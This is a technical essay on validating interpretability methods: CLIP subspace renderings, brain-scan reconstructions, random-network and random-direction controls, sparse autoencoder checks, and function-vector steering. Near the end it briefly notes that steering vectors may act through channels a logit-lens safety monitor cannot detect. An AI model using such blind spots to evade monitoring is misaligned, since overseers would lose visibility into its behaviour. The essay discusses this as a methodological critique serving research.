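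The software is independent of CLIP, so it provides a fairer test than another CLIP score would. The counting rule is crude, though. It requires only two shared letters, which is lenient for a ten-letter prompt, but it would also miss the text-like texture in some "forget to spell" images for nonsense prompts, which looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. Materzyńska and colleagues acknowledge that this projection can't avoid text altogether. Some images still contained the whole prompt, and others contained a few of its letters.

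When they trained "forget to spell" without the orthogonality penalty, the images collapsed into a single pattern on a red background. These images would pass a test for missing letters, but they have also lost the meaning of the prompt. A low text detection rate is therefore weak evidence on its own and should be paired with a second measurement, such as how often people can match the images to their prompts.

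### What the images prove

The optimizer searches for images that score highly under W, so the images show what the learned projection responds to. Training had already rewarded the "learn to spell" projection for placing a string near a picture of its letters, so letters are expected in the images. But the images also show that the projection's behaviour carries over to new words and to synthetic pictures unlike those in the training data.

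The generated images do not show that CLIP treats the subspace as a unit. A 64-row W contains 32,768 adjustable numbers, which were trained to make spelling easy to match. In this respect W resembles a probe, and it is applied only to the final output of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder could mix spelling and appearance in all its earlier layers and still produce a final vector from which a linear map can separate them.

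The test on misleading labels comes closer to showing what the network uses. Materzyńska and colleagues took 180 photographs of 20 objects with eight misleading written labels. Ordinary CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4 percent of the images, and CLIP with the "forget to spell" projection did so in 77.2 percent. (The project page gives the number of images as 200, but the percentages fit 89 and 139 correct answers out of 180.) The projection had been trained only on digitally added text, so these photographs were a new kind of image for it.

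Projecting the vector before classification is an intervention on CLIP's output, and the resulting improvement shows that the discarded dimensions carried much of the written label's influence on the answer. This result is better evidence than the generated images because the researchers did not optimize the photographs to produce it. It does not show how the encoder computes that influence.

### Controls for a projected image

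Materzyńska and colleagues compared their projections with ordinary CLIP and with projections trained without the penalty. Random projections of the same size would be a useful addition. When a random projection reduces d dimensions to k, the similarity of two perpendicular vectors typically moves away from zero by about

√(1/k − 1/d).

Projecting from 512 dimensions to 256 gives an error of about 0.04. Images generated from a random 256-dimensional subspace should therefore show much the same things as those from ordinary CLIP, including letters. If the letters disappeared from these images too, the smaller number of dimensions alone would explain their absence. At 64 dimensions the error grows to about 0.12, so the images would probably be worse, but they should have no special tendency to contain words.

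Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give a general reason for such controls. The evidence in a convincing output is the ratio

Λ = Pr(convincing | the claim is true) / Pr(convincing | the claim is false).

Suppose a spelling projection yields legible words for 60 percent of prompts. The ratio of this rate to the rate for random projections is 2 if random projections yield legible words for 30 percent of prompts, and 60 if they do so for 1 percent. Making the images sharper can't improve this ratio if it makes images from the spelling projection and from random projections equally convincing.

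The control projections should also keep the same share of the vector's length as the projection being tested. A random 64-dimensional subspace keeps about 35 percent of a 512-dimensional vector's length, and a trained one may keep far more or far less. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the method can produce an equally clear image whether the projection keeps a large part of the vector or almost none of it.

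Repeating the experiment with an unrelated generator would help separate the projection's effect from VQGAN's. Letters that appear with both generators are more likely to come from the projection.

Even then, people may not see what the projection detects. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, studied the main directions along which CLIP's vectors for a set of paintings vary. Almost invisible changes to one image, of at most 4.4 percent of the brightness range per pixel, moved its coordinate on the first direction from 0.03 to 0.43. Likewise, an image without visible letters could contain a faint pattern that the projection responds to as if it were text.

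### Subspaces for nouns and adjectives

In *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023), Oldfield and colleagues looked for a different division of CLIP's space, between what an object is and how it looks. They assumed that nouns mostly name objects and adjectives mostly describe appearance, and used about 140,000 words from the WordNet dictionary as examples. For nouns, the method finds the matrix W, with k perpendicular unit columns, that maximizes

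(1 − λ)‖WᵀX_noun‖² − λ(‖WᵀX_adj‖² + ‖WᵀX_verb‖² + ‖WᵀX_adv‖²).

Each X holds the CLIP vectors of one part of speech. With λ = ½, the method favours directions in which nouns vary strongly and other words vary little. The solution is the leading eigenvectors of a single matrix, so the method needs no training run and little tuning.

CLIP's unit-length vectors lie on a sphere. An ordinary projection leaves it, and rescaling the result exaggerates whatever remains. Oldfield and colleagues therefore projected in the flat space that touches the sphere at the mean vector μ:

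Π(z) = Exp_μ(WWᵀ Log_μ(z)).

Log_μ(z) is an arrow at μ that points along the sphere towards z and is as long as the arc between them. WWᵀ keeps the part of the arrow in the subspace, and Exp_μ follows the shortened arrow back onto the sphere:

Exp_μ(v) = cos(‖v‖) μ + sin(‖v‖) v/‖v‖.

To remove a subspace instead of isolating it, I − WWᵀ takes the place of WWᵀ.

For example, let μ = (0, 0, 1) and z = (0.288, 0.384, 0.878), and let the subspace contain only the first coordinate. The arrow from μ to z is (0.3, 0.4, 0), and the part kept is (0.3, 0, 0). Exp_μ maps this to (0.296, 0, 0.955), which has length 1 and about as much of the first coordinate as z. An ordinary projection would give (0.288, 0, 0), and rescaling that to length 1 would give (1, 0, 0). If z has no component in the subspace, the spherical version returns μ. A generator will still produce an image from μ, and that image would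 make a good baseline.

The researchers passed the projected vectors to Paella, a text-to-image model that takes CLIP vectors as input. An artist's name usually produced a mix of portraits of the artist and pictures in the artist's style. Removing the noun subspace left the style, and removing the adjective subspace left the person. Removing the adjective subspace also removed "stormy" and "red" from other prompts, as expected if it represents appearance in general. Parts of speech can't separate two nouns with the same spelling, such as "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine.

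Oldfield and colleagues tested the subspaces numerically with a smaller CLIP model. They first projected each word's vector onto each subspace. Words from the matching part of speech had much longer projections than other words, and the separation was clearer than with two simpler methods. They then projected image vectors onto the noun subspace before classifying the images. This raised accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets. On ImageNet, for example, it rose from 56.5 to 57.8 percent.

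The classification results support the images less than they seem to. They come from a 500-dimensional noun subspace of a 512-dimensional space, so projection removed only 12 dimensions. Most of the images come from a different CLIP model with 1,024 dimensions, from which the researchers removed 768. Any two 768-dimensional subspaces of that space share at least 512 dimensions, so the noun and adjective subspaces used for many of these images overlap heavily.

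Accuracy rose most, from 37.8 to 44.7 percent, on a dataset of facial expressions, where the task is not really to name an object, so removing those 12 dimensions may help for reasons other than isolating nouns. With a larger CLIP model, accuracy rose on 11 of the 15 datasets.

The number of dimensions removed also affects what a reader sees. As the researchers removed more adjective dimensions from a snowy scene, the snow gradually disappeared. For the artists' names, they removed only 32 noun dimensions, because that was enough. If a researcher picks the number by looking at the images, they are no longer an independent test of the subspace.

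### A subspace that predicts colours and changes them

A stronger design uses a generator that contains the subspace under study. *The Latent Color Subspace* (Pach, Bader and colleagues, 2026) examines FLUX.1 [Dev], a text-to-image model. FLUX generates images in a compressed space, where a vector z describes each image patch. It starts with noise vectors, refines them over 50 steps, and then uses a decoder to turn them into pixels.

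Pach and colleagues encoded 400 images of a single solid colour and averaged the patch vectors of each one. Three perpendicular directions accounted for all the variation among the averages. If these directions are the columns of B and μ is the mean, the colour coordinates of a patch are

c = Bᵀ(z − μ).

The first coordinate runs from light to dark. The other two arrange the hues in a circle, with greys near the centre and saturated colours further out. With reference points for black, white and six hues, simple geometry converts any c into a hue, a saturation and a lightness.

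Solid colours differ in only three ways, so finding three directions is less surprising than it sounds, although a curved arrangement of the colours could have needed more than three. The result also doesn't show that these directions control colour in pictures of real objects, which the researchers tested in two ways.

The researchers first predicted the final colours from unfinished images, using a formula that corrects for the way coordinates spread out as generation proceeds. They measured the error on a standard scale of perceived colour difference, where 0 is a perfect match. For images of objects, the error in the average colour at step 10 was 13, the same as when they ran FLUX's own decoder on the unfinished image. For plain coloured walls, the formula had an error of 9, compared with 23 for the decoder. The wall comparison favours the formula, however, because the researchers had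 computed the correction for each step from the same 26 wall images.

They then moved the colour coordinates towards a target colour at step 9, left everything else in the vectors unchanged, and let FLUX finish the picture. The prompt did not mention a colour. On a standard colour test, the share of objects with the requested colour rose from 9 to 72 percent, compared with 79 percent when the prompt named the colour. In a finer test with 51 target colours, the average error was 14 when they edited only the object's patches and 23 when they named the colour in the prompt. That comparison favours the edit because a name such as "dark chartreuse" specifies a colour less exactly than three numbers do.

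This is more direct evidence that a model uses the information it encodes than the CLIP images provide. FLUX, the model under study, drew the pictures itself, so the change in colour passed through its remaining steps. The coordinates also predicted colours in unedited runs, so they carry colour information without any intervention.

The edits changed more than colour. A steak edited to be red looked raw, and a stump edited to be green looked covered in moss. The later steps apparently adapted the object to its new colour. An edit confined to three dimensions can therefore change other content, even if those dimensions encode only colour. Overall, the edits preserved the objects' outlines better than changing the prompt did.

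### Measuring how well an image matches its vector

When a separate generator draws the picture, one can at least measure whether the result matches the vector it is supposed to show. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, built a decoder around this measurement. At each step of a pretrained diffusion model, their method estimates the finished image x̂, computes its vector f(x̂) in the network under study, and uses the gradient of

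‖f(x̂) − f_s‖²

to steer the next step towards the target vector f_s. The generator needs no training for the network in question, but one image takes about two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card.

They took target vectors from 200 photographs and decoded them into images for CLIP's image encoder. In a repeat run, the average squared distance to the target was 0.06 for one dataset's photographs and 0.09 for the other's. The nearest other photograph in the full datasets was 1.2 to 1.3 away on average. In the main run, every generated image was closer to its target than the nearest real photograph was. Three graduate students could recognise the main objects in about 90 percent of the generated images, though many looked unrealistic.

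For the network ResNet-50, Shirahama and colleagues compared their guided method with RCDM, a diffusion model that other researchers had trained to generate images from such vectors. RCDM's images looked plausible, but their average squared distance to the target was 277, compared with 8.6 for the guided method. The distance for the nearest real photograph was 71, so a different photograph would usually have been a closer match than RCDM's image.

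Some images closely matched their target even though the raters could not recognise the object. One showed a wolf whose body was put together wrongly. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP is not very sensitive to anatomy, but the diffusion model may also have failed to generate a wolf that satisfied the guidance.

The result most relevant to the spelling study comes from using the CLIP vectors of captions as targets. The generated images reached an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with their targets, compared with 0.25 for the photographs that the captions described and 0.10 for unrelated photographs. Yet the generated images looked nothing like the photographs. CLIP places images and texts in different regions of its space, so optimizing an image toward a text vector can move it into a region that contains no real photographs.

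VQGAN with CLIP uses the same kind of target, although its images were often recognisable. Training W on pairs of images and texts may have narrowed the gap between the two regions within each projection. Comparing the scores of generated images and real photographs inside each projection would show whether it did.

### How a strong generator invents detail

Even a precise match leaves much of a picture undetermined, because many images can have nearly the same projected vector. A strong generator produces a realistic one. If a projected vector specifies only "small, round, green food", the generator still has to add a bowl, a table and lighting. These added details are the visual counterpart of confabulation in text decoders.

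*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that turn brain scans into pictures of what a person is looking at. In both, a linear model translates the scan into features, including CLIP features, and a text-to-image diffusion model generates the picture from them. The pictures looked impressive on the dataset for which the methods were developed. On another dataset, designed so that test images did not resemble training images, they were still realistic but much less accurate. The methods rendered simple geometric shapes as realistic scenes, while an older method, which optimizes an image to match features from several layers of a vision network, reproduced the shapes faithfully.

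The first dataset had made the task easier than it seemed. Its images fell into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, skiing and aeroplanes, and the same groups appeared in training and testing. The linear translation also limits what it can predict. Its output is always a weighted sum of the feature vectors y_i from training,

ŷ = m_1 y_1 + m_2 y_2 + …,

where the scan determines only the weights. If the training vectors vary in few ways, so do the predictions. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed one group from training and tested on it, the model often never identified that group. When they compared each predicted CLIP vector with the true one and 8,859 training vectors, the true one was almost never the closest.

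The researchers then shuffled the brain data so that it held no information about the images. One of the two methods still produced convincing pictures when they chose the best of five attempts, as that method's original study had done. They argue that the translation mostly classifies the scan into a familiar category and the diffusion model generates the rest.

They also ran a recovery check, giving the generator an image's true features instead of features predicted from a scan. The text-guided methods generated the right kind of scene but did not reproduce the image. Better brain data could not have restored the lost detail, because the generator did not recover it even from the true features.

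A reconstruction can score well despite this kind of invention. In a common test, a program decides whether a reconstruction is closer to the true image than to one other image. If the test images fall into two equal categories and the reconstruction conveys only the category, the program chooses correctly in every comparison across categories and in half of those within them, for an accuracy of 75 percent. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a related problem with reconstructions made only from predicted CLIP features. These scored about 75 percent when the comparison also used CLIP, but were near chance when it used pixels.

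They use assumed numbers to show how little realism helps distinguish genuine reconstructions from spurious ones. If 95 percent of genuine reconstructions and 90 percent of spurious ones look realistic, the ratio of these rates, Λ, is only 1.06. If the test is instead to pick the true image from 100 candidates, and genuine reconstructions succeed 90 percent of the time while spurious ones succeed at the chance rate of 1 percent, Λ is 90.

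Images generated from CLIP subspaces carry the same risk, probably more so with Paella than with VQGAN, because Paella learned to generate a complete picture from any CLIP vector. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain scans, recommends both a recovery check and a control with no signal. For a projected subspace, a researcher could first give the generator the complete vector of a known photograph and measure how much of the photograph it reproduces. The researcher could then give it a vector with nothing left in the subspace, such as the mean μ in the spherical method. Anything that appears in both this control picture and the subspace's picture can appear without any contribution from the subspace.

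## Selection effects and missing baselines

Researchers could still get convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans when they kept the best of five attempts. Renderings of neural networks have the same weakness. Someone who tries many components, layers or seeds and publishes the best result may be showing a pattern that chance would have produced in at least one of those attempts. To judge a published example, a reader needs to know how many others were tried and how often a meaningless component would look just as good.

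### Where choice enters

Before a word list appears in a paper, researchers choose which components to show, which layer to take them from, how many top tokens to print, which random seed to use, which texts to run through the network, and who names the pattern.

Choosing which components to show matters most when there are many to choose from. Suppose 2 percent of random directions yield a word list that readers call coherent. A researcher who decodes 12,000 directions should then expect 0.02 × 12,000 = 240 coherent lists, even if none of the directions has a particular role in the network. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The share of lists that are coherent is therefore more informative than examples of coherent lists. If 1,200 of the 12,000 lists were coherent, luck could account for about a fifth of those 1,200.

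Random seeds, which set an image generator's starting noise, cause the same problem. Suppose a word appears in 10 percent of generated images by chance. With 20 independent seeds, the probability that at least one image contains the word is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If a paper prints only that image, readers cannot tell whether the word appeared with one seed or with all of them.

The training seed also affects which components exist to be decoded. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly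 every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them hardly affected the model's predictions. As a group, however, they occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't pure noise. Each seed seems to divide the same region differently. A word list for one feature from one autoencoder may therefore describe an arbitrary division of real structure.

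Researchers also choose how many tokens to list and which layer to decode, and a longer list makes it easier to find a few words that belong together. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) prints the top ten tokens at layer 22 for a steering vector from a model fine-tuned to behave safely, and many of them relate to caution. The researchers limited their freedom to pick favorable results by also grading the top ten tokens at every layer from 20 to 29 and reporting that vectors for other tasks did not appear interpretable. Some freedom remained because they did the grading themselves, knowing which concept they hoped to find.

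*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) avoids this judgement by counting how often a task's correct output is among the top 1, 5 or 10 tokens. This method works only for tasks that have a correct output.

### One neuron, several concepts

The choice of text can completely change what a component appears to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They searched 624,712 sentences from four sources for the ones that most activated each neuron in the last layer.

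Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who used only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern and named the neuron after it.

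To measure how common this was, the researchers used sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron or a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which source it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
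|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random sentences show that people were not simply imagining the patterns. Random directions also produced patterns, however, so the patterns were not special to neurons. With only the random-sentence baseline, researchers would have concluded that most neurons in the layer are meaningful. Across the four sources, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

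Bolukbasi and colleagues partly attribute the illusion to how sentences are arranged in BERT's space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and a simple classifier could tell the sources apart with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Similarly, Italy's northernmost villages are German-speaking and Japan's northernmost towns include fishing ports, but "north" means neither "German-speaking" nor "fishing".

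They tested this explanation by comparing the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for neurons with a pattern (0.026) than for those without one (0.010), but both figures are low on a scale that runs to 1. The test therefore supports the claim that clustering contributes to the patterns more strongly than the researchers' conclusion that it is their main source.

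Differences between the people judging the sentences also contributed to the problem. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6. The illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most remote 10 percent of the Quora sentences, so unusual sentences were not the only cause.

Some directions were consistently related to words. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a common token rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. About 1.6 percent of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, which is rare but far more than chance would produce across all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their study covers one model and mainly its last layer, so the rates may differ in other models and layers.

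### Networks that have learned nothing

A random direction in BERT still belongs to a trained network, so a more drastic control is to apply the whole method to a network with random weights. In a famous precedent from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

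In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran such a test on sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained token vectors, and in another they randomized those too. They trained autoencoders on each network's activations and drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder.

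A language model described each feature from the passages that activated it. To score the description, a language model read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the feature activated on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. When the researchers instead fed the trained network a new random vector for every token, scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, even though it could not distinguish the trained network from random ones.

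One probable reason is that a random network still preserves much of its input. The same token always enters as the same vector, and random layers transform that vector without erasing what distinguishes it from others. An autoencoder can then find a feature that responds to "Paris", and that description will be accurate, but its accuracy doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that the scores did not reflect. In random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or very few, while in trained networks they responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, which fits earlier work that distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. Another earlier study found much more structure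 in trained chess networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have found something learned, not that they find nothing in trained models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine and should take the form of a statistical test. A researcher computes a score T for the real network, then repeats the entire method on B control networks. The p-value is

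p = (1 + number of controls that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 controls, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes on every layer of BERT. The probes predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Later layers came closer to passing. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

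A third test checked whether Pythia-160M encodes where places are. The trained token vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and about 38 percent after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so the model adds geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

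These results do not mean that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. They mean that much of this information was already available from the tokens. Different controls answer different questions:

| Control | What an equally good result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the trained network | The chosen direction is not special |
| Trained token vectors, random layers | The structure was already in the token vectors |
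| Entirely random network | The structure comes from the text or the architecture |
| Trained network, fresh noise for each token | The scoring method rewards almost anything |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes proposed for these failures, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers have reinvented case by case. This is its answer to researchers who may see the failures as flaws in particular methods that better methods will fix. The paper also argues that tests against controls cannot solve the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

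### Random directions in recent work

Several 2026 papers included random directions in their experiments. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features each on Gemma-2-2B. In one version, every feature's decoder vector stayed fixed at a random direction, so the autoencoder could learn when to use that direction but couldn't change it. In a less strict version, the vectors could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

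The softer version's feature descriptions predicted activations with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for ordinary autoencoders. It did as well as they did on a test of editing one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts.

That version is not really random, however. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is large enough to allow substantial learning. The version with fixed vectors is the stricter control, and it did worse on the editing test, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74.

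Another test picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other text. At one setting, even the autoencoders with fixed vectors did as well as the other kind, and both reached 70 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

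A few random vectors may be too weak a control because their results can vary widely. *GEMS* (2026) tested vectors meant to represent viewpoints such as utilitarianism by adding them to a model and measuring whether related words became more probable. The words became more probable in about 77 percent of cases on average, and the effect was significant in all six conditions. With random vectors, the average was about 48 percent, but the rate ranged from 10 to 76 percent, and the effect was significant in 4 of 18 conditions.

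If the threshold was the usual 5 percent, only about one of the 18 should have been significant. A likely reason is that a random vector also makes some words more likely than others, consistently across prompts. A significant shift in word probabilities is therefore weak evidence that a vector has the intended meaning. The consistency across all six conditions is better evidence, though three random seeds are too few to show how often random vectors would produce it.

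A larger set of controls can also show where a result stops holding. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) studied a direction associated with how common words are in general. It measured how much of this direction models' prediction states contained and compared the result with 200 random directions for each model. In models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the states contained much more of the chosen direction than of the random ones, but at 405 billion the difference nearly disappeared. Some decline was expected because random vectors come closer to right angles as the number of dimensions grows, but the comparison showed that the actual decline was steeper.

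### Human explanations as the standard

Another way to check an interpretation is to compare it with one published by human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received a list of components that earlier researchers had linked to a task, ran experiments on each, including the logit lens and activation patching, and described the component's role. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions each of the agent's descriptions matched. Across six tasks, the agent seemed competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system that could not choose its own experiments.

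The published explanations were an unreliable standard for grading agents. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that described the head more accurately than this label would have received a lower score.

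Agreement can also come from memory. Claude listed the components of one well-known GPT-2 circuit and their published roles when asked directly, without any experiments. To test whether the agent relied on this knowledge, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled share exceeded 70 percent, so it did use the evidence. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still recognize the real results or because it remembered the answer.

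Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human explanations. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this test to score how well a system had grouped heads by function, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, depending on the task, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21.

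The scores also show a selection effect. On a task about acronyms, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02 over 15 attempts, but the best one scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts' grouping. Reporting only the best attempt would have made the agent appear to surpass the experts.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to choose examples at random, as Geva et al. and Heap et al. did. Readers can then estimate how often a method works, including on components that nobody would have picked for a figure. If a paper also shows hand-picked examples, it should state how many candidates they were chosen from.

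Controls have to go through the same selection as the real result. If a researcher decodes 32 layers and reports the best one, it should be compared with the best of 32 layers in each control. The same applies to seeds, prompts and the number of tokens. Comparing a selected result with an average control would make almost any method look successful.

Fixing a prediction in advance greatly reduces the number of controls needed. If a researcher tests all 12,000 directions from the first illustration, the Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/12,000. Reaching that threshold with the p-value formula above would take about 240,000 controls, while testing a single direction chosen beforehand takes 19. Other corrections are less strict, but a specific prediction still has an advantage.

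Such a prediction can be verified if researchers pre-register it, recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the rule for success before they see the results. This practice became common in psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. For a word list, the record might specify the layer, the number of tokens, the words that would count, and the random directions for comparison. It should also name several text sources, since a prediction about neuron 221 tested only on Quora text would have succeeded for the wrong reason.

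Blind rating helps keep researchers' expectations from influencing how patterns are named. Raters should see real and control renderings mixed together, without knowing which are which or what the researchers expect. Naming and checking should also be separate, with one person describing the pattern and another using the description to predict how the component responds to new inputs, as in the tests of synthetic images. Because raters differ so much in how readily they find patterns, at least two should rate each rendering, and researchers should report their disagreements.

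Blinding doesn't help if the rater already knows the answer, and an AI judge may have memorized a published explanation. Similarly, a verbalizer may answer from the question alone, which is why it matters to compare its answers with those of a baseline that doesn't receive the activations.

Researchers should also report the whole distribution of scores, because an average can hide differences. Two methods might both average 0.7, one because every component scores about 0.7 and the other because half score 1 and half score 0.4. Plotting the scores of real and control components together shows how far they overlap. It also helps to test the scoring method itself on a known best case as well as a random one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses autoencoders with random or shuffled weights, and a perfect one built from the true features of synthetic data. A benchmark that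 can't distinguish the perfect autoencoder from the random ones is of little use for comparing real autoencoders.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. A striking word list or image found by browsing can be a good reason to study a component. To turn it into evidence, the researcher has to test the proposed meaning on texts, seeds or components that were not used to find it.

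## How often renderings agree with interventions

A rendering can hold up on new texts and seeds even if the network doesn't use what the rendering shows. To measure how well renderings predict use, researchers can decode a component, intervene on it, and count how often the two results match. Each comparison has four possible outcomes.

| | The intervention has the predicted effect | It does not |
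|---|---|---|
| The component is readable | The two tests agree | The content may be present but unused |
| The component is unreadable | The decoder misses something the network can act on | The component may be irrelevant, or both tests may have failed |

The three-coordinate model from the first section has both kinds of mismatch. Rendering it produces "cat", which does not affect the output, and misses the third coordinate, which determines the output.

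### Function vectors

*Steerable but Not Decodable* fills in this table for 72 combinations of task and model. Its author, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task without seeing examples of it. To compute one, Nadaf took 15 prompts that each gave five worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new country. He then took the same 15 inputs without the examples. If h is the activation at the last position of a prompt, at some layer, the function vector is

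FV = average of h with examples − average of h without examples.

To steer the model, he added a multiple of this vector to h in a prompt without examples. He tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 at different layers and kept the best result.

The 12 tasks included antonyms, plurals, capitals, English-to-Spanish translation, and naming a word's first letter. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight phrasings, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =". Nadaf also tested each phrasing's vector on the other seven, which gives 8 × 7 × 12 × 6 = 4,032 transfer pairs.

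The vectors usually transferred well between phrasings. In the base Llama model, antonym vectors gave 74 percent accuracy both on their own phrasing and on the others. The largest drop in that model was for Spanish translation, from 83 to 66 percent. The angle between two phrasings' vectors barely helped predict transfer. It explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained.

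For most tasks, steering counted as correct if the answer appeared in the first five generated tokens. The logit lens counted as correct if the answer's first token was among its top ten. Nadaf applied the lens to prompts without examples or steering, and used its best layer. For both methods, success meant an accuracy above 10 percent.

Nadaf had expected to find tasks where the lens could decode the answer but steering failed, but he reports the opposite pattern, shown in the first row below. He defines steering success by the average accuracy over the eight phrasings, but the published counts match the accuracy for the best phrasing. The second row shows the counts under his stated definition, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

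| Steering accuracy used | Both succeed | Lens only | Steering only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best phrasing (published counts) | 58 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Average of eight phrasings | 53 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

The second row is somewhat unfair to steering, because the lens scores also seem to come from the best phrasing. In three of its eight lens-only cases, the task was to reverse a sentence's sentiment. The lens only had to choose between positive and negative, so a 10 percent threshold means little. Still, the near absence of lens-only cases depends heavily on phrasing. The paper's own results also include exceptions to the claim that steering always did at least as well as the lens. For Spanish translation in the base Mistral model, for example, the lens scored 100 percent and steering 92 percent.

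In the published counts, the lens succeeded in 61 of 72 cases and steering in 68. They agreed in 59 cases, or 82 percent, but two unrelated tests with these success rates would agree 81 percent of the time. With a threshold this low, success with the lens is almost no help in predicting whether steering will succeed.

### Is the answer hidden or absent?

The most striking steering-only case is capitals in the base Llama model. Steering at layer 4 reached 88 percent accuracy with the best phrasing, but the lens never scored above 5.6 percent. Nadaf infers that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers, and that they work through channels the lens can't detect. He warns that safety monitoring based on the lens could miss such steering.

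However, the lens reached its 5.6 percent at layer 32, the last layer, where it is the same as the model's output. So without steering, the model rarely had the capital among its ten most likely next tokens, and there may have been no answer to decode. In that case, the mismatch would show that the vector makes the model retrieve a capital it otherwise would not.

Nadaf also applied the lens to the steered run, which is a fairer test. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens's accuracy on the colours of objects from 1 to 92 percent. In the base Llama model, the lens's accuracy on capitals did not exceed 7.8 percent at any layer, even with steering. He suggests that Mistral's steering vectors write the answer into the residual stream, while those of Llama and Gemma redirect attention or change what the MLPs do.

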